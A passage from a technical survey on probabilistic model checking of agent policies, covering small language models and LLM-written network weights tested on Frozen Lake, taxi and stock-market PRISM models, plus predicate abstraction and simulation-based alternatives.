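Without a fixed seed, the tool would still build a chain, because it requests one action per state from the language model. The chain would contain one random reply for each state, and a second build might contain different replies.

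A deployed model that samples freely draws a new reply on every visit to a state, so the seeded result can be far from the model's true value. Suppose a model answers "left" or "up" with equal probability in cell 0 of Frozen Lake and otherwise acts like the trained network. With free sampling, it behaves like the earlier policy that flips a coin in cell 0, which reaches the frisbee with probability 14/17. A seeded check returns 14/17 for the seeds that give "left", about half of them, and 0 for those that give "up".

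An exact check of the sampled policy needs the probability of each action in each state, to serve as weights in the chain, as Gross and Spieker did for stochastic networks. For a language model, an action's probability is the total probability of all replies that the parser reads as that action:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_{\omega:\,O(\omega)=a} f(\omega\mid I(s))$$

Here $f(\omega\mid I(s))$ is the probability of the reply $\omega$. If the model answers with a single word, the sum has only a few important terms, such as "LEFT" and "Left". If it writes out its reasoning first, the sum includes every line of reasoning that could end in "left", and the number of possible texts grows quickly with length. In separate work on generated text, Gross and colleagues needed a chain of 260,351 states to cover five tokens from a Mistral model, even after dropping less likely tokens. Encoding the chain took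 over six hours, and building and checking it took another seven.

Ollama, the software that ran the five models, did not give access to token probabilities in October 2025. A release the following month added them, and according to its API reference, Ollama can return probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. A tool could assign the remaining probability to an extra state to obtain bounds, as with the unlikely actions of a softmax policy.

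Estimating the probabilities from repeated replies would be slow, because estimating them to within 0.01 takes about 18,400 replies per state. Among the models that reached all 17 states of Frozen Lake, the fastest built its chain in 3 seconds with one reply per state. With 18,400 replies per state, the same model would need about 15 hours.

Another way to make the policy deterministic is to set the *temperature* to 0, which makes the model always choose the most likely token. This may not be enough in practice. Gross notes that models running on a cloud service can still give different replies to the same prompt. Storing the replies in a table and running the agent from it would avoid the problem.

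### Five small models on three tasks

The five models have between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. For comparison, Gross and colleagues checked networks trained by deep Q-learning with the same setup as in 2022.

| Policy | Taxi: runs out of fuel | Time (s) | Frozen Lake: falls into water | Time (s) | Stock Market: goes bankrupt | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 34 | 0.98 | 15,276 | timeout | over 18,000 |
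| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 13 | 0.97 | 13 | 0.15 | 678 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 7 | 0.96 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 21 | 0.96 | 14 | 0 | 133 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 8 |
| Trained network | 0 | 5 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On Frozen Lake, four of the models steer the agent into the water almost every time. An agent that picks directions at random falls in with probability 0.986, so these models' replies are barely better than chance.

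The two Gemma models may not have accounted for the slippery ice. A policy that always takes a shortest path to the frisbee has a water risk of 0.96, regardless of how it breaks ties, and induces a chain of 17 states and 39 transitions. Both Gemma chains have exactly this size and risk. Other policies could produce the same numbers, but always taking a shortest path would be a natural mistake for a model that leaves out slipping when it plans a route, even though the prompt mentions it.

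These results show that the method works, but they are little evidence of what language models can do now, because the five models are far behind those of late 2026. In November 2026, Gross had two much larger models write the weights of small networks for the same lake, and every network reached the frisbee with the highest possible probability.

Generating the model's replies takes up most of the build time. Llama needed about one second per state on the stock market. At that rate, building a chain with a million states, like that of the 10×10 collision grid, would take over 11 days, compared with 52 minutes for the collision network. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, averaged 15 minutes per state on Frozen Lake but only about six seconds on the taxi. A few extremely long replies may explain the difference. On the stock market, DeepSeek-R1's check reached the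 five-hour limit.

### A water risk of zero

Mistral's chain on Frozen Lake has only 4 states and 10 transitions, so the agent can visit only four cells. Mistral appears to be the safest policy there, with a water risk of 0 compared with 0.18 for the trained network.

Those cells must be the top row, and Mistral must have answered "up" in all of them:

| Cell | Action | Next cells | Transitions |
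|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | up | 0, 1 | 2 |
| 1 | up | 0, 1, 2 | 3 |
| 2 | up | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 3 | up | 2, 3 | 2 |

No other policy reaches only four states. If the agent could move down from cell 0, it would enter cell 4 and from there either fall into a hole or go on to cell 8 and beyond, so it would reach more than four states. If it stays in the top row, "up" is the only action in cells 1, 2 and 3 that can't move it down, either directly or by slipping. The agent therefore pushes against the upper wall forever, sliding left and right, and reaches the frisbee with probability 0.

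The check of the water query was correct, but the query measures only one way to fail. The query for reaching the frisbee reveals the other:

```
P=? [ F WATER=true ]
P=? [ F s=15 ]
```

| Policy | Frisbee | Water | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Shortest path, ignoring the ice | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An "until" query such as `P=? [ !"water" U "goal" ]` combines the two requirements into the probability of reaching the goal without first falling in the water. On this lake it gives the same result as the frisbee query, because a fall ends the run. It is a good requirement for deciding whether to use a policy, but it gives 0 both for an agent that always falls in the water and for one that gets stuck, while two separate queries distinguish these problems.

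Mistral's zero water risk also depends on the seed. Suppose that, with free sampling, Mistral answers "up" 99% of the time in every cell and gives one of the other directions otherwise. Each of the other directions has a one in three chance of moving the agent down, so the agent leaves the top row about once in 300 moves. Half of these moves end in a hole. The others end in cell 4 or 6, where "up" often slips the agent into a hole. By a hand calculation, the water risk is above 0.99, and the agent falls in after roughly 400 moves on average. The seeded check would still return 0 whenever the seed gave "up" in all four cells of the top row.

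#### Safe taxis and safe traders

The other two tasks have the same weakness. All five taxi chains have as many transitions as states, so each is a single path with no random steps. For the three models that run out of fuel, the 11 states are consistent with a tank that goes from 10 units to 0 without a refill. The two safe taxis must end in a loop that includes the gas station. Probably none of the models delivered a passenger, because a delivery would normally be followed by a new passenger at a random location, which would add a random step to the chain. This is not surprising, since the prompt asked only for fuel and never mentioned passengers.

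A further problem with the DeepSeek-R1 result is that two of the model's replies contained no valid action, so the parser used its default action instead. If the tool asked for one reply per state, the default chose the action in two of the chain's six states. The risk of 0 may therefore be due to the default rather than the model, and a different default could have left the taxi without fuel.

In the stock market environment, three models have a bankruptcy risk of 0. A trader who never buys anything can't go bankrupt, and the prompt specifies that any illegal choice counts as holding. Without a query for reaching the target capital of 50, the results can't show whether these models traded well or did nothing.

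### When the choice depends on the past

Each prompt in the 2025 study describes only the current state, and the model keeps no record of earlier prompts. In practice, language models often receive the whole conversation so far. Such an agent may choose "left" on its first visit to cell 6 and "up" on its second. A Markov chain with only one state for cell 6 cannot represent this difference.

*Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) gives the general definition of the induced chain. If the policy uses the past, the chain's states are all the finite histories of the run. On Frozen Lake, each move has up to three outcomes, so there can be 59,049 histories after 10 moves and about 3.5 billion after 20. Without a limit on the number of moves, the chain is infinite, even though the lake has only 17 states.

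A small, fixed memory is much easier to handle. If the prompt contains the previous cell as well as the current one, the chain needs a state for each possible pair, at most 49 on Frozen Lake. Treating each pair as a state makes the policy memoryless again.

The general form of such a policy is a *finite-state controller*. It has a finite set of memory nodes, a rule $\delta$ that chooses an action from the current node and observation, and a rule $\eta$ that chooses the next node. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the transition probabilities of the induced chain as

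$$P\big((s,n),(s',n')\big)=\eta(n'\mid n,z)\sum_a \delta(a\mid n,z)\,Tr(s,a,s'),$$

where $n$ is the memory node and $z$ is the agent's observation in state $s$. The chain has at most as many states as the number of environment states times the number of memory nodes.

Memory is most useful when the agent can't observe the full state. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) gives an example with three states that look the same to the agent. The agent must reach the target with probability at least 0.9, and a controller with two memory nodes does this by alternating between "up" and "down". A deterministic policy without memory can't alternate, because it has to choose the same action in all three states.

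#### Recurrent networks

A *recurrent* neural network has a memory, a list of real numbers called the hidden state, which it updates after every observation. These numbers can take infinitely many values, so querying the network once per environment state is not enough.

Carr and colleagues replace this memory with a finite one. They insert a small extra network that compresses the hidden state into a few entries, each −1, 0 or 1. Three entries give at most 27 memory nodes, and ten give at most 59,049. They run the modified network many times, record which node follows which, and use the resulting table as a finite-state controller. If the induced chain doesn't meet the requirement, they allow more memory or train the network further.

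Hudák and colleagues also extract a controller from a trained recurrent network and check it with Storm. Their method outperformed the best existing solvers on problems with large state spaces. In both cases, the computed probability is for the controller, which only approximates the network, so the guarantee doesn't hold if the network itself is run.

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the network itself. For a given observation, they ask what share of the hidden states that could arise in practice leads to an undesired action. They prove that computing this share exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, so they estimate it by sampling, with a bound on the error. The share measures how often a single decision goes wrong, not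 the probability that a run ends badly.

#### Chains fitted to recorded runs

A language model agent that browses the web or writes code has a long memory, and there is usually no MDP of its environment. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) included no study that applies PRISM-style PCTL model checking to such agents' plans. It suggests learning a Markov chain from records of the agent's runs and checking that chain instead.

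*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a Markov chain to a language model agent's runs. It groups similar steps, such as planning or calling a tool, into states and counts how often one state follows another, much as the sepsis model does with patients. It then tests whether knowing the previous state, as well as the current one, improves predictions of the next. If so, the fitted chain is not a good model of the agent. A second test compares the predicted time to success with the actual time in runs not used for fitting. In seven controlled test cases, the predicted probability of success within a given number of steps was off by at most 0.053. The method has not yet been tried on raw records from the standard agent benchmarks.

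A fitted chain is estimated from records that may not include rare failures. To avoid treating unseen transitions as impossible, the method adds one imaginary observation to each count, including the counts for ending in success and in failure. This can distort the results of queries without a step limit. For example, Mistral's endless runs on Frozen Lake have a true probability of eventual success of 0. A chain fitted to those runs, with one state per cell, would give 1/2, because every state would have one imaginary observation of success and one of failure.

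## Taxi networks whose weights a language model wrote

When a language model acts as the policy, the tool must query it for every reachable state to build the chain. The language model can instead write the weights of a small neural network once, and the tool then queries only that network. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of game-playing networks directly, without training or testing the networks. Some of them played better than networks trained with PPO for 100 million steps.

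Game scores come from sample runs. Gross applied the idea to PRISM models in November 2026 so that Storm could compute each network's probability of success instead. Two open-weight large language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, wrote the networks' weights.

### Turning a rule into weights

Each neuron in a hidden layer multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the results, and adds a constant. It then applies ReLU, $\mathrm{relu}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which replaces a negative result with 0. Gross explains in the prompt how to build rules from such neurons.

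The variables in these PRISM models are integers, so two neurons are enough to test whether a variable $f$ is at least $c$:

$$\mathrm{relu}(f-c+1)-\mathrm{relu}(f-c)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f\ge c\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If $f$ is at least $c$, the first term is larger than the second by 1. If $f$ is smaller, both terms are 0. A neuron in the next layer can join $m$ such tests with "and" by computing $\mathrm{relu}(g_1+\dots+g_m-(m-1))$, which is 1 if every test gives 1, and 0 otherwise.

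Suppose that the gas station is in column 0 and that the taxi should drive west if it is in any other column and has less than 4 units of fuel. With $x$ as the taxi's column, the first hidden layer needs four neurons:

$$h_1=\mathrm{relu}(x),\quad h_2=\mathrm{relu}(x-1),\quad h_3=\mathrm{relu}(fuel-3),\quad h_4=\mathrm{relu}(fuel-4)$$

The difference $h_1-h_2$ is 1 if $x\ge1$, and $h_3-h_4$ is 1 if there are at least 4 units of fuel. The rule needs the opposite of the fuel test, which is $1-(h_3-h_4)$. Joining the two conditions gives a single neuron in the second layer:

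$$r=\mathrm{relu}\big((h_1-h_2)+1-(h_3-h_4)-1\big)=\mathrm{relu}(h_1-h_2-h_3+h_4)$$

| Column | Fuel | $h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3, 2, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 3, 2, 4, 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 7 | 0, 0, 4, 3 | relu(−1) = 0 |

A weight of 100 from $r$ to the output for "west" makes the taxi drive west unless another action scores higher. A more urgent rule, such as one for dropping off a passenger who has arrived, can have a weight of 1,000. If all the weights are small whole numbers, the arithmetic is exact, so rounding can't change which action scores highest.

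The taxi network has ten inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons each and six outputs, with 1,606 weights in total. The Frozen Lake network has one input, the agent's position, and one hidden layer of 16 neurons, with 100 weights in total. By a hand count, 16 neurons are just enough to represent every deterministic policy on the lake's 17 states.

### Writing, repairing and checking

The language model receives the PRISM code, the property, the shape of the network and the rule that replaces unavailable actions. It returns all the weights, a short explanation of what the neurons do, and 5 to 20 sample states, each with the action the network should choose. The program runs the network on these states. If the network chooses a different action, the weights don't encode the intended policy, and the language model gets up to two more attempts.

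The most common mistake was a network of the wrong shape, which appeared in 40 of 95 replies. In 38 of those, a layer had 30, 31, 33 or 34 rows instead of 32. Gross suspects that the language models lose count when they write a long matrix.

An optional repair step comes next. Storm solves the full model and lists the optimal actions for every state in which the query is still undecided. An action is optimal if the best possible probability is still attainable after taking it. The program calculates the network's *accuracy*, the share of these states in which the network picks an optimal action, and shows the language model up to 200 of the network's errors. After at most five rounds of edits, the program keeps the most accurate network. This step works only for models small enough for Storm to compute the best policy directly.

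Only then does COOL-MC build the induced chain for Storm to check. If the probability misses the bound, the next prompt contains:

- the computed probability and the bound
- the network's choices in up to 200 reachable states, starting with any unavailable actions
- one simulated run of at most 60 steps

The prompt doesn't identify the choice that caused the failure, so the language model has to infer it from the PRISM code. The language model then edits the weights, and COOL-MC builds a new chain. The loop ends when the property holds or after five checks, and it returns the best network Storm has checked. The loop may not find a good network, but the user always learns the probability Storm computed for the one it returns.

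### Optimal at the first attempt

Each language model wrote networks for Frozen Lake, the taxi and the stock market, with three runs per environment. The taxi had to complete two jobs. One job from the starting position used a full tank, so the taxi had to refuel at least twice. The trader had to turn a capital of 5 into 50, so a trader that did nothing would fail. The required probability was the best possible value minus a small allowance for Storm's numerical error.

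| Environment | Written by | Accuracy as first written | Accuracy after table repair | Probability of success | Requests per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | DeepSeek | 100% | 100% | 0.822 | 1.0 |
| | Kimi | 97.9% | 100% | 0.822 | 1.3 |
| Taxi, two jobs | DeepSeek | 59.5% | 79.7% | 1 | 8.0 |
| | Kimi | 98.8% | 100% | 1 | 4.0 |
| Stock Market | DeepSeek | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1.7 |
| | Kimi | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1.0 |

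All 18 networks reached the best possible probability of success as first written, before the language models had seen any optimal actions or results from Storm. The table repair raised the accuracy but could not improve this probability.

However, 18 networks are a small sample. If one network in ten were faulty, a sample of 18 would still contain no faulty networks about 15% of the time.

### Wrong choices in states the taxi never enters

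Two of DeepSeek's three taxi networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of the full model's 8,560 states. Both still completed the two jobs with probability 1.

This is possible because the induced chain contains only the states that the network's choices lead to. Gross does not report the sizes of these chains, but the taxi network that Gross and colleagues trained in 2022 reached only about 3% of the full model's states. A taxi that always refuels in time is never far from the gas station with an almost empty tank, so the network's choice for that situation makes no difference.

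None of the errors can affect what the taxi does. If the probability of success is 1 at the start, it must also be 1 in every state the taxi can reach before finishing, and a wrong action in any of those states would lower it. Each error must therefore be either in a state the taxi cannot reach or a choice of an unavailable action whose replacement happened to be optimal.

*Counterexample Explanation by Learning Small Strategies in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) uses the same idea to simplify policies. It assigns each state an importance, which is zero if the state lies on no path from the start to the target. It also notes that a policy may reach many states so rarely that its choices there hardly matter. Accuracy gives each of these states the same weight as the starting state.

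Accuracy can also look too high. When success is already impossible, every available action counts as optimal because the best possible probability of success is 0. On Frozen Lake, this happens in 5 of the 16 states in the table (the four holes and the absorbing state), so every network scores at least 31%.

### How a repair broke a working network

A taxi that runs out of fuel with a passenger on board leaves the passenger stranded. Gross therefore added a requirement that the taxi must never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel before it has completed both jobs:

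```
P>=1 [ !(passenger & fuel<4) U jobs_done=2 ]
```

Four of the six taxi networks met this requirement, although their prompts had not mentioned it. The other two met it with probability 0. They completed both jobs every time, but always broke the fuel rule before finishing them.

Gross then ran the whole procedure six more times with the new requirement in the prompt, and all six runs ended with a network that met it. In one of DeepSeek's runs, the first network had an accuracy of 37.9% but met the requirement with probability 1. The table repair raised its accuracy to 98.4%, and the probability fell to 0. After one round of feedback from the model checker, the probability returned to 1.

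The repair corrected thousands of choices in states the taxi never entered, and it also changed what the taxi did on its actual route. The full model for this query has 6,880 states, so an accuracy of 98.4% leaves up to 110 errors. One error is enough to change the result if it lies on the route. The main source of randomness in the taxi model is where the next passenger appears, so an error during the first job would affect every run. That would explain a probability of exactly 0.

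Even 100% accuracy would not rule this out. On Frozen Lake, "up" counts as an optimal action in cell 0, but the trained network would never reach the frisbee if it chose "up" there. A taxi could fail similarly by driving out of the gas station and back forever. Leaving the station refills the tank, so both jobs remain possible after each move, but the taxi never completes them.

The model checker's feedback was more useful because it concerned the states that the network reached. The order of the steps also contributed to the problem. The procedure runs the table repair before it first checks the chain, so it replaced a network that already worked. Checking first would have ended this run immediately, as it would have ended 23 of the 24 runs in the study.

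The table did help in the remaining run. None of DeepSeek's attempts passed the test on the sample states, and the network the program eventually accepted chose the intended action in only 7 of the 15. It met the fuel requirement with probability 0 until the table repair fixed it.

Feedback from the model checker led to a repaired network only once in the study, so there is little evidence of how well this step works in general. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for reading, fixing and writing weights, found that language models could write working control policies from scratch but lacked the precision to fix existing networks without causing other damage. DeepSeek's table repair had the same problem. But Gross's prompts make editing easier by including the language model's own explanation of the network.

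### A third job

Gross also tested whether the six original taxi networks could complete three jobs, keeping their weights, changing only the constant `MAX_JOBS` in the PRISM model, and building a new chain for each network. Four networks completed all three jobs with probability 1, and the other two, one from each language model, with probability 0.

The two-job query could not have revealed this failure, because its result is settled once the second job is done. The table of optimal actions ends at the same point. After the table repair, all three of Kimi's networks had an accuracy of 100%, yet one of them never completed a third job.

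The number of completed jobs is one of the network's inputs, and before the two-job goal it is always 0 or 1. Gross does not identify the faulty weights, but the following shortcut shows how a third job could cause trouble. Suppose that a rule applies if the taxi has completed at least one job and a second test $g$ gives 1. Since the number of jobs is only ever 0 or 1, the language model can save a neuron by using that number directly as the first test:

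$$r=\mathrm{relu}(jobs\_done+g-1)$$

This works for the first two jobs, but once they are completed, $r$ is at least 1 even if $g$ is 0. If $g$ tests for low fuel and the rule sends the taxi to the gas station, the taxi will then head there even with a full tank.

Hiding the number of completed jobs from the network would prevent this error, and COOL-MC has an option for disabling inputs. The best action does not depend on that number, which determines only when the run ends. But the taxi might start its third job at a location or fuel level that never occurred at the start of its second, so the longer task would still need its own check. Gross suggests checking each network on a family of models with different numbers of jobs and returning any failures to the language model.

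### Small networks for published models

Gross describes the study's figures as indicative. The largest model had 16,496 states, each setting had only three runs, and the cloud service can return different weights for the same prompt. The PRISM files are also public, and Frozen Lake is a well-known exercise, so the language models' training data may have included the PRISM models or suitable policies.

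Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra for this kind of recall in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. They asked it for networks that play the arcade game Breakout with left and right swapped, or with the board upside down. These networks averaged 515 points, about as many as its networks for the normal game, whereas a network written for the normal game scored almost nothing on either variant. Astra therefore had not simply reproduced a known network. A similar test for DeepSeek and Kimi would move the holes on Frozen Lake, since Storm can compute the best possible value for any layout.

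The same two language models did much worse on Breakout, where the original network has 20,486 weights. Kimi's networks scored between 19 and 68, while the Python programs it wrote for the game averaged 439. DeepSeek's networks scored between 2 and 12. Kimi could evidently write a good strategy in Python but could not express it in weights, and the miscounted rows in Gross's study suggest that longer matrices make writing weights harder.

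Networks with written weights can be easier to understand than trained ones. Astra's Breakout network has only 815 nonzero weights. Goworek and colleagues had two language models translate it back into Python, and both programs chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Gross proposes using the model checker to test a language model's explanation of a network it wrote. If the explanation identifies a neuron as the one that sends the taxi to refuel while carrying a passenger, one can disable that neuron and rebuild the chain. If the taxi then breaks the fuel requirement, the network depends on that neuron to meet it.

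## Planning problems too large to enumerate

The largest model in the study of written weights had 16,496 states, few enough for COOL-MC to query a network in every state it reached. Planning problems can be much larger. One truck delivery problem from Saarland University has more than 11.7 million possible starting states. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) presents a method for checking networks on such problems without visiting the states one by one. The method groups states and uses a solver to find which actions the network can choose in at least one state of each group.

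The state variables are integers within fixed limits. Separate conditions describe the start states and the unsafe states. A network passes if, from every start state, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most a given bound.

### The average start and the worst start

The results for the bridge and sepsis models are averages over many starting points, so they can hide poor performance from some of them. On Frozen Lake, the trained network reaches the frisbee with an average probability of 0.81 when the agent starts in a random open cell, but the probability from cell 6 is only 0.53.

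Finding the worst start state requires no new algorithm, because solving the chain gives a value for every state. But the chain must then contain every start state and every state reachable from them. For the delivery problem, that is at least 11.7 million states.

### Grouping states with predicates

A *predicate* is a condition on the state variables, such as `w>=150`. States that satisfy the same predicates form a group. Ten predicates produce at most 1,024 groups, however large the ranges of the variables are.

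Suppose a truck carries a load of $w$ kilograms, where $w$ is between 0 and 1,000 and starts at 200 or more. It can drive fast, with a crash probability of 0.5, or slowly, with a crash probability of 0.1. If it arrives, it unloads, so $w$ becomes 0, and an empty truck makes no more trips. The probability of a crash must be at most 0.2.

The network has one hidden neuron, $h=\mathrm{relu}(w-100)$. It gives "slow" the score $h$ and "fast" the score 49.5, so the truck drives slowly when it carries 150 kg or more.

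For each group and action, the method uses a solver to check whether the group contains a state in which the network chooses that action, and to find which groups the action can lead to. The solver treats the network as a set of constraints. To find out whether the truck ever drives fast with at least 150 kg, it looks for a load with $w\ge150$ and $h<49.5$. The neuron creates two cases. If $w\le100$, then $h=0$, but this contradicts $w\ge150$. If $w>100$, then $h=w-100$, which is at least 50. No such load exists, so this one query shows that the truck never drives fast with any of the 851 loads in this range.

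The groups become the states of a small MDP. Two states in the same group may behave differently, so a group can have several possible actions. The maximum probability of a crash in this MDP is an upper bound on the true probability. The method begins with a single predicate, the unsafe condition, and adds others when it finds a false alarm:

| Added predicates | Groups of loads before a crash | Upper bound | Suspected violation | Why it is false |
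|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0–1,000 | 1 | a fast first trip | the network drives slowly with every starting load |
| `w>=150` | 0–149, 150–1,000 | 1 | a slow trip, then a fast one | the truck is empty after the first trip |
| `w>=150`, `w>=1` | 0, 1–149, 150–1,000 | 0.1 | none | |

Adding two predicates lowers the bound to 0.1, which proves that the network meets the requirement from all 801 starting loads. If the model measured the load in grams, a callback would query the network about 800,000 times, but the number of groups in the abstraction would not change.

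### Checking a suspected violation

In a larger problem, a suspected violation usually consists of many paths. The method collects them in order of probability until their total exceeds the bound. It first checks whether the environment allows them, because this takes less computation, and then whether the network would select their actions. The paths also need a common start state. Two paths with probability 0.15 each don't violate a bound of 0.2 if one requires a load of 300 kg and the other a load of 700 kg.

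If the network's choice causes the false alarm, the method separates the state that the truck is actually in from a state in the same group where the network makes the suspected choice. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) introduced this step for models without probabilities. The step only approximates the boundary between the network's choices. In the example, the solver happened to return 149 kg as a load with which the truck drives fast. If it had returned 120 kg, the new predicate would have been `w>120`, the truck would still have driven fast with some of the loads in the upper group, and the method would have needed another round. The method always finishes, because in the worst case every state ends up in its own group.

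Repeating the check with different bounds narrows the probability down from both sides. For the truck, a bound of 0.05 leads to a real violation, since even a slow trip has a crash probability of 0.1.

### Bounds for 32 cases

Vinzent and colleagues tested three kinds of problem. In Blocksworld, the network restacks four, six or eight blocks, and a state is unsafe if too many blocks are on the table, where they sometimes drop by accident. In the 8-puzzle, some tiles must stay out of certain positions. In Transport, the truck may drop a package if it loads more than one. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each. Every run had a limit of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. Some of the results were:

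| Problem | Neurons per layer | Probability of reaching an unsafe state | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 16 | 0.37–0.41 | 18 |
| 4 blocks | 32 | 0.25–0.27 | 33 |
| 4 blocks | 64 | 0.17–0.19 | 7,553 |
| 6 blocks | 32 | 0.27–0.30 | 14,227 |
| 8 blocks | 32 | 0.95–1 | 31,376 |
| 8-puzzle | 16 | 0.95–1 | 5,434 |
| 8-puzzle | 32 | 0.1–1 | over the limit |
| Transport | 16 | 0.1–1 | over the limit |

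The method narrowed the bounds to within 0.05 of each other in 16 of the 32 cases. In ten of those 16, the network reaches an unsafe state with probability at least 0.95. In 11 of the unfinished cases, including all four for Transport, the bounds were still more than 0.8 apart.

The lowest upper bound for any network was 0.19, so the method did not prove any network in the study reasonably safe. This may be because the researchers made the problems riskier. In 2023, Vinzent and colleagues had proved that networks for many of the same problems, without the added risks, never reach an unsafe state.

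For four blocks, going from 32 to 64 neurons per layer increased the time from 33 seconds to over two hours. Each extra neuron gives the solver two more cases to handle, but the networks also behave differently, so size may not be the only reason.

Restricting the network to available actions also made the analysis harder. Nine of the 13 cases with this restriction ran out of time or memory. Implementing the restriction in a callback takes a line or two of code.

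### How the other model checkers received the network

Vinzent and colleagues also ran five general model checkers on the same problems: Storm, PRISM, ePMC, Modest and PET. Only Storm solved any problem within the limits. It solved one, with six blocks and a network with 16 neurons per layer, in 180 seconds, while the abstraction took less than 80. They called their approach "superior" in the 2025 workshop version of the paper, but in the 2026 version they conclude only that encoding the network in the input languages of these tools is ineffective.

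That conclusion is more accurate because the encoding put the network inside the model. The neurons' values became variables, which the model computed in internal steps before each action. ePMC and Modest could store these values as real numbers. The other three tools needed integers, so the researchers rounded the network's numbers, and the encoded network may sometimes choose a different action from the original.

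None of the five tools tested used a callback, and COOL-MC was not among them, so this isn't a fair test of the callback construction, which keeps the network outside the model.

An earlier experiment, in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022), used essentially the callback construction without the probabilities. Its program listed the start states, ran the network from each of them and followed every possible outcome, skipping states it had already seen. It checked a small racing problem with 1,000 start states in less than a second, but ran out of its 4 GB of memory on the six-block, eight-block, 8-puzzle and Transport problems.

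### Where the states come from

In the models from 2022, these problems are so large because each block or tile has a cost counter, which goes up when a move fails. By a hand count, four blocks have only 125 possible arrangements, six have 7,057 and eight have 695,417, including those with a block in the robot's hand. The 8-puzzle has 362,880. If each counter had ten possible values, the number of states would rise to 1.25 million for four blocks and about 70 trillion for eight.

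Some of the networks ignore these costs. If they don't receive the counters as inputs, and the counters don't affect which moves are possible, a modeller can delete the counters without changing the probability of reaching an unsafe state. A callback would then need at most 125 queries for four blocks. The network with 64 neurons per layer is one of those that ignore the costs. The abstraction took over two hours on it, but its chain without the counters would probably take about a second to build and solve.

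An advantage of the abstraction is that it automatically identifies which variables matter. In the 2022 experiments on blocks, it ran fastest with predicates that described everything except the costs. If a network takes costs into account, however, the counters have to stay in the model. Listing every state then seems infeasible with six or eight blocks, and grouping states is more promising.

Transport has no such counters. With 15 packages and ten locations, it has about 33 million states by a hand count. That is over ten times as many as in the largest chain that COOL-MC built in 2022, but only a third of the 100 million in the largest models that Kohlen and colleagues solved. Enumeration might well succeed here with more memory and a network that processes many states at once, whereas the abstraction yielded almost no information in 12 hours.

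### What the callback handles and the abstraction does not

Gross and colleagues object that encoding the network limits which architectures a tool can handle. The Saarland method supports feed-forward ReLU networks that always choose the same action in a given state. A softmax policy, a quantum circuit or a language model would need a new encoding, which may not be possible, whereas a callback needs only the policy's output.

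Checking the chain also gives a single value, up to numerical error, instead of an interval. This helps when comparing two networks whose intervals overlap, but an interval with an upper bound of 0.19 is enough to show that a crash probability is at most 0.2.

The abstraction also checks only whether the system reaches an unsafe state. Vinzent and colleagues leave it to future work to prove that a network eventually reaches its goal. A policy like Mistral's on Frozen Lake, which pushes against the wall forever, would pass their safety check because its probability of reaching an unsafe state is 0. On a Markov chain, a second query for the probability of reaching the goal would expose the problem with little extra computation.

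*Verified Probabilistic Policies* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) uses abstractions with probability intervals for systems with continuous variables, whose states can't be enumerated.

### Simulation with MoGym

MoGym trains a network on a formal model, then runs the network in that model many times to estimate how often it reaches the goal without entering a bad state. This avoids both the long list of states and the solver. Gross and colleagues described COOL-MC's support for permissive policies and altered inputs as its main difference from MoGym. For someone choosing between the tools, it matters more that COOL-MC builds the whole chain, while MoGym samples from it.

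Sampling error can make a network appear better than the best policy. In one test, MoGym estimated that a trained network reached its goal with probability 0.8657, although the highest possible probability was 0.8645. The difference is within the estimate's margin of error, which was 0.01 at 95% confidence.

*PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) explains that a 95% confidence level guarantees that if the whole experiment were repeated many times, at least 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true value. Many standard formulas achieve this only on average over different true values, so the paper recommends stricter methods for safety-critical uses, which generally need more runs. The PyDSMC tool also works with ordinary simulators, for which no formal model exists.

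As Vinzent and colleagues pointed out in 2022, simulation is poorly suited to large sets of start states. Drawing a random start for each run estimates the average, and a few dangerous starts among 11.7 million would hardly change it. Finding the worst start would require a separate estimate for each one. The abstraction can cover all the starts at once if it finishes.
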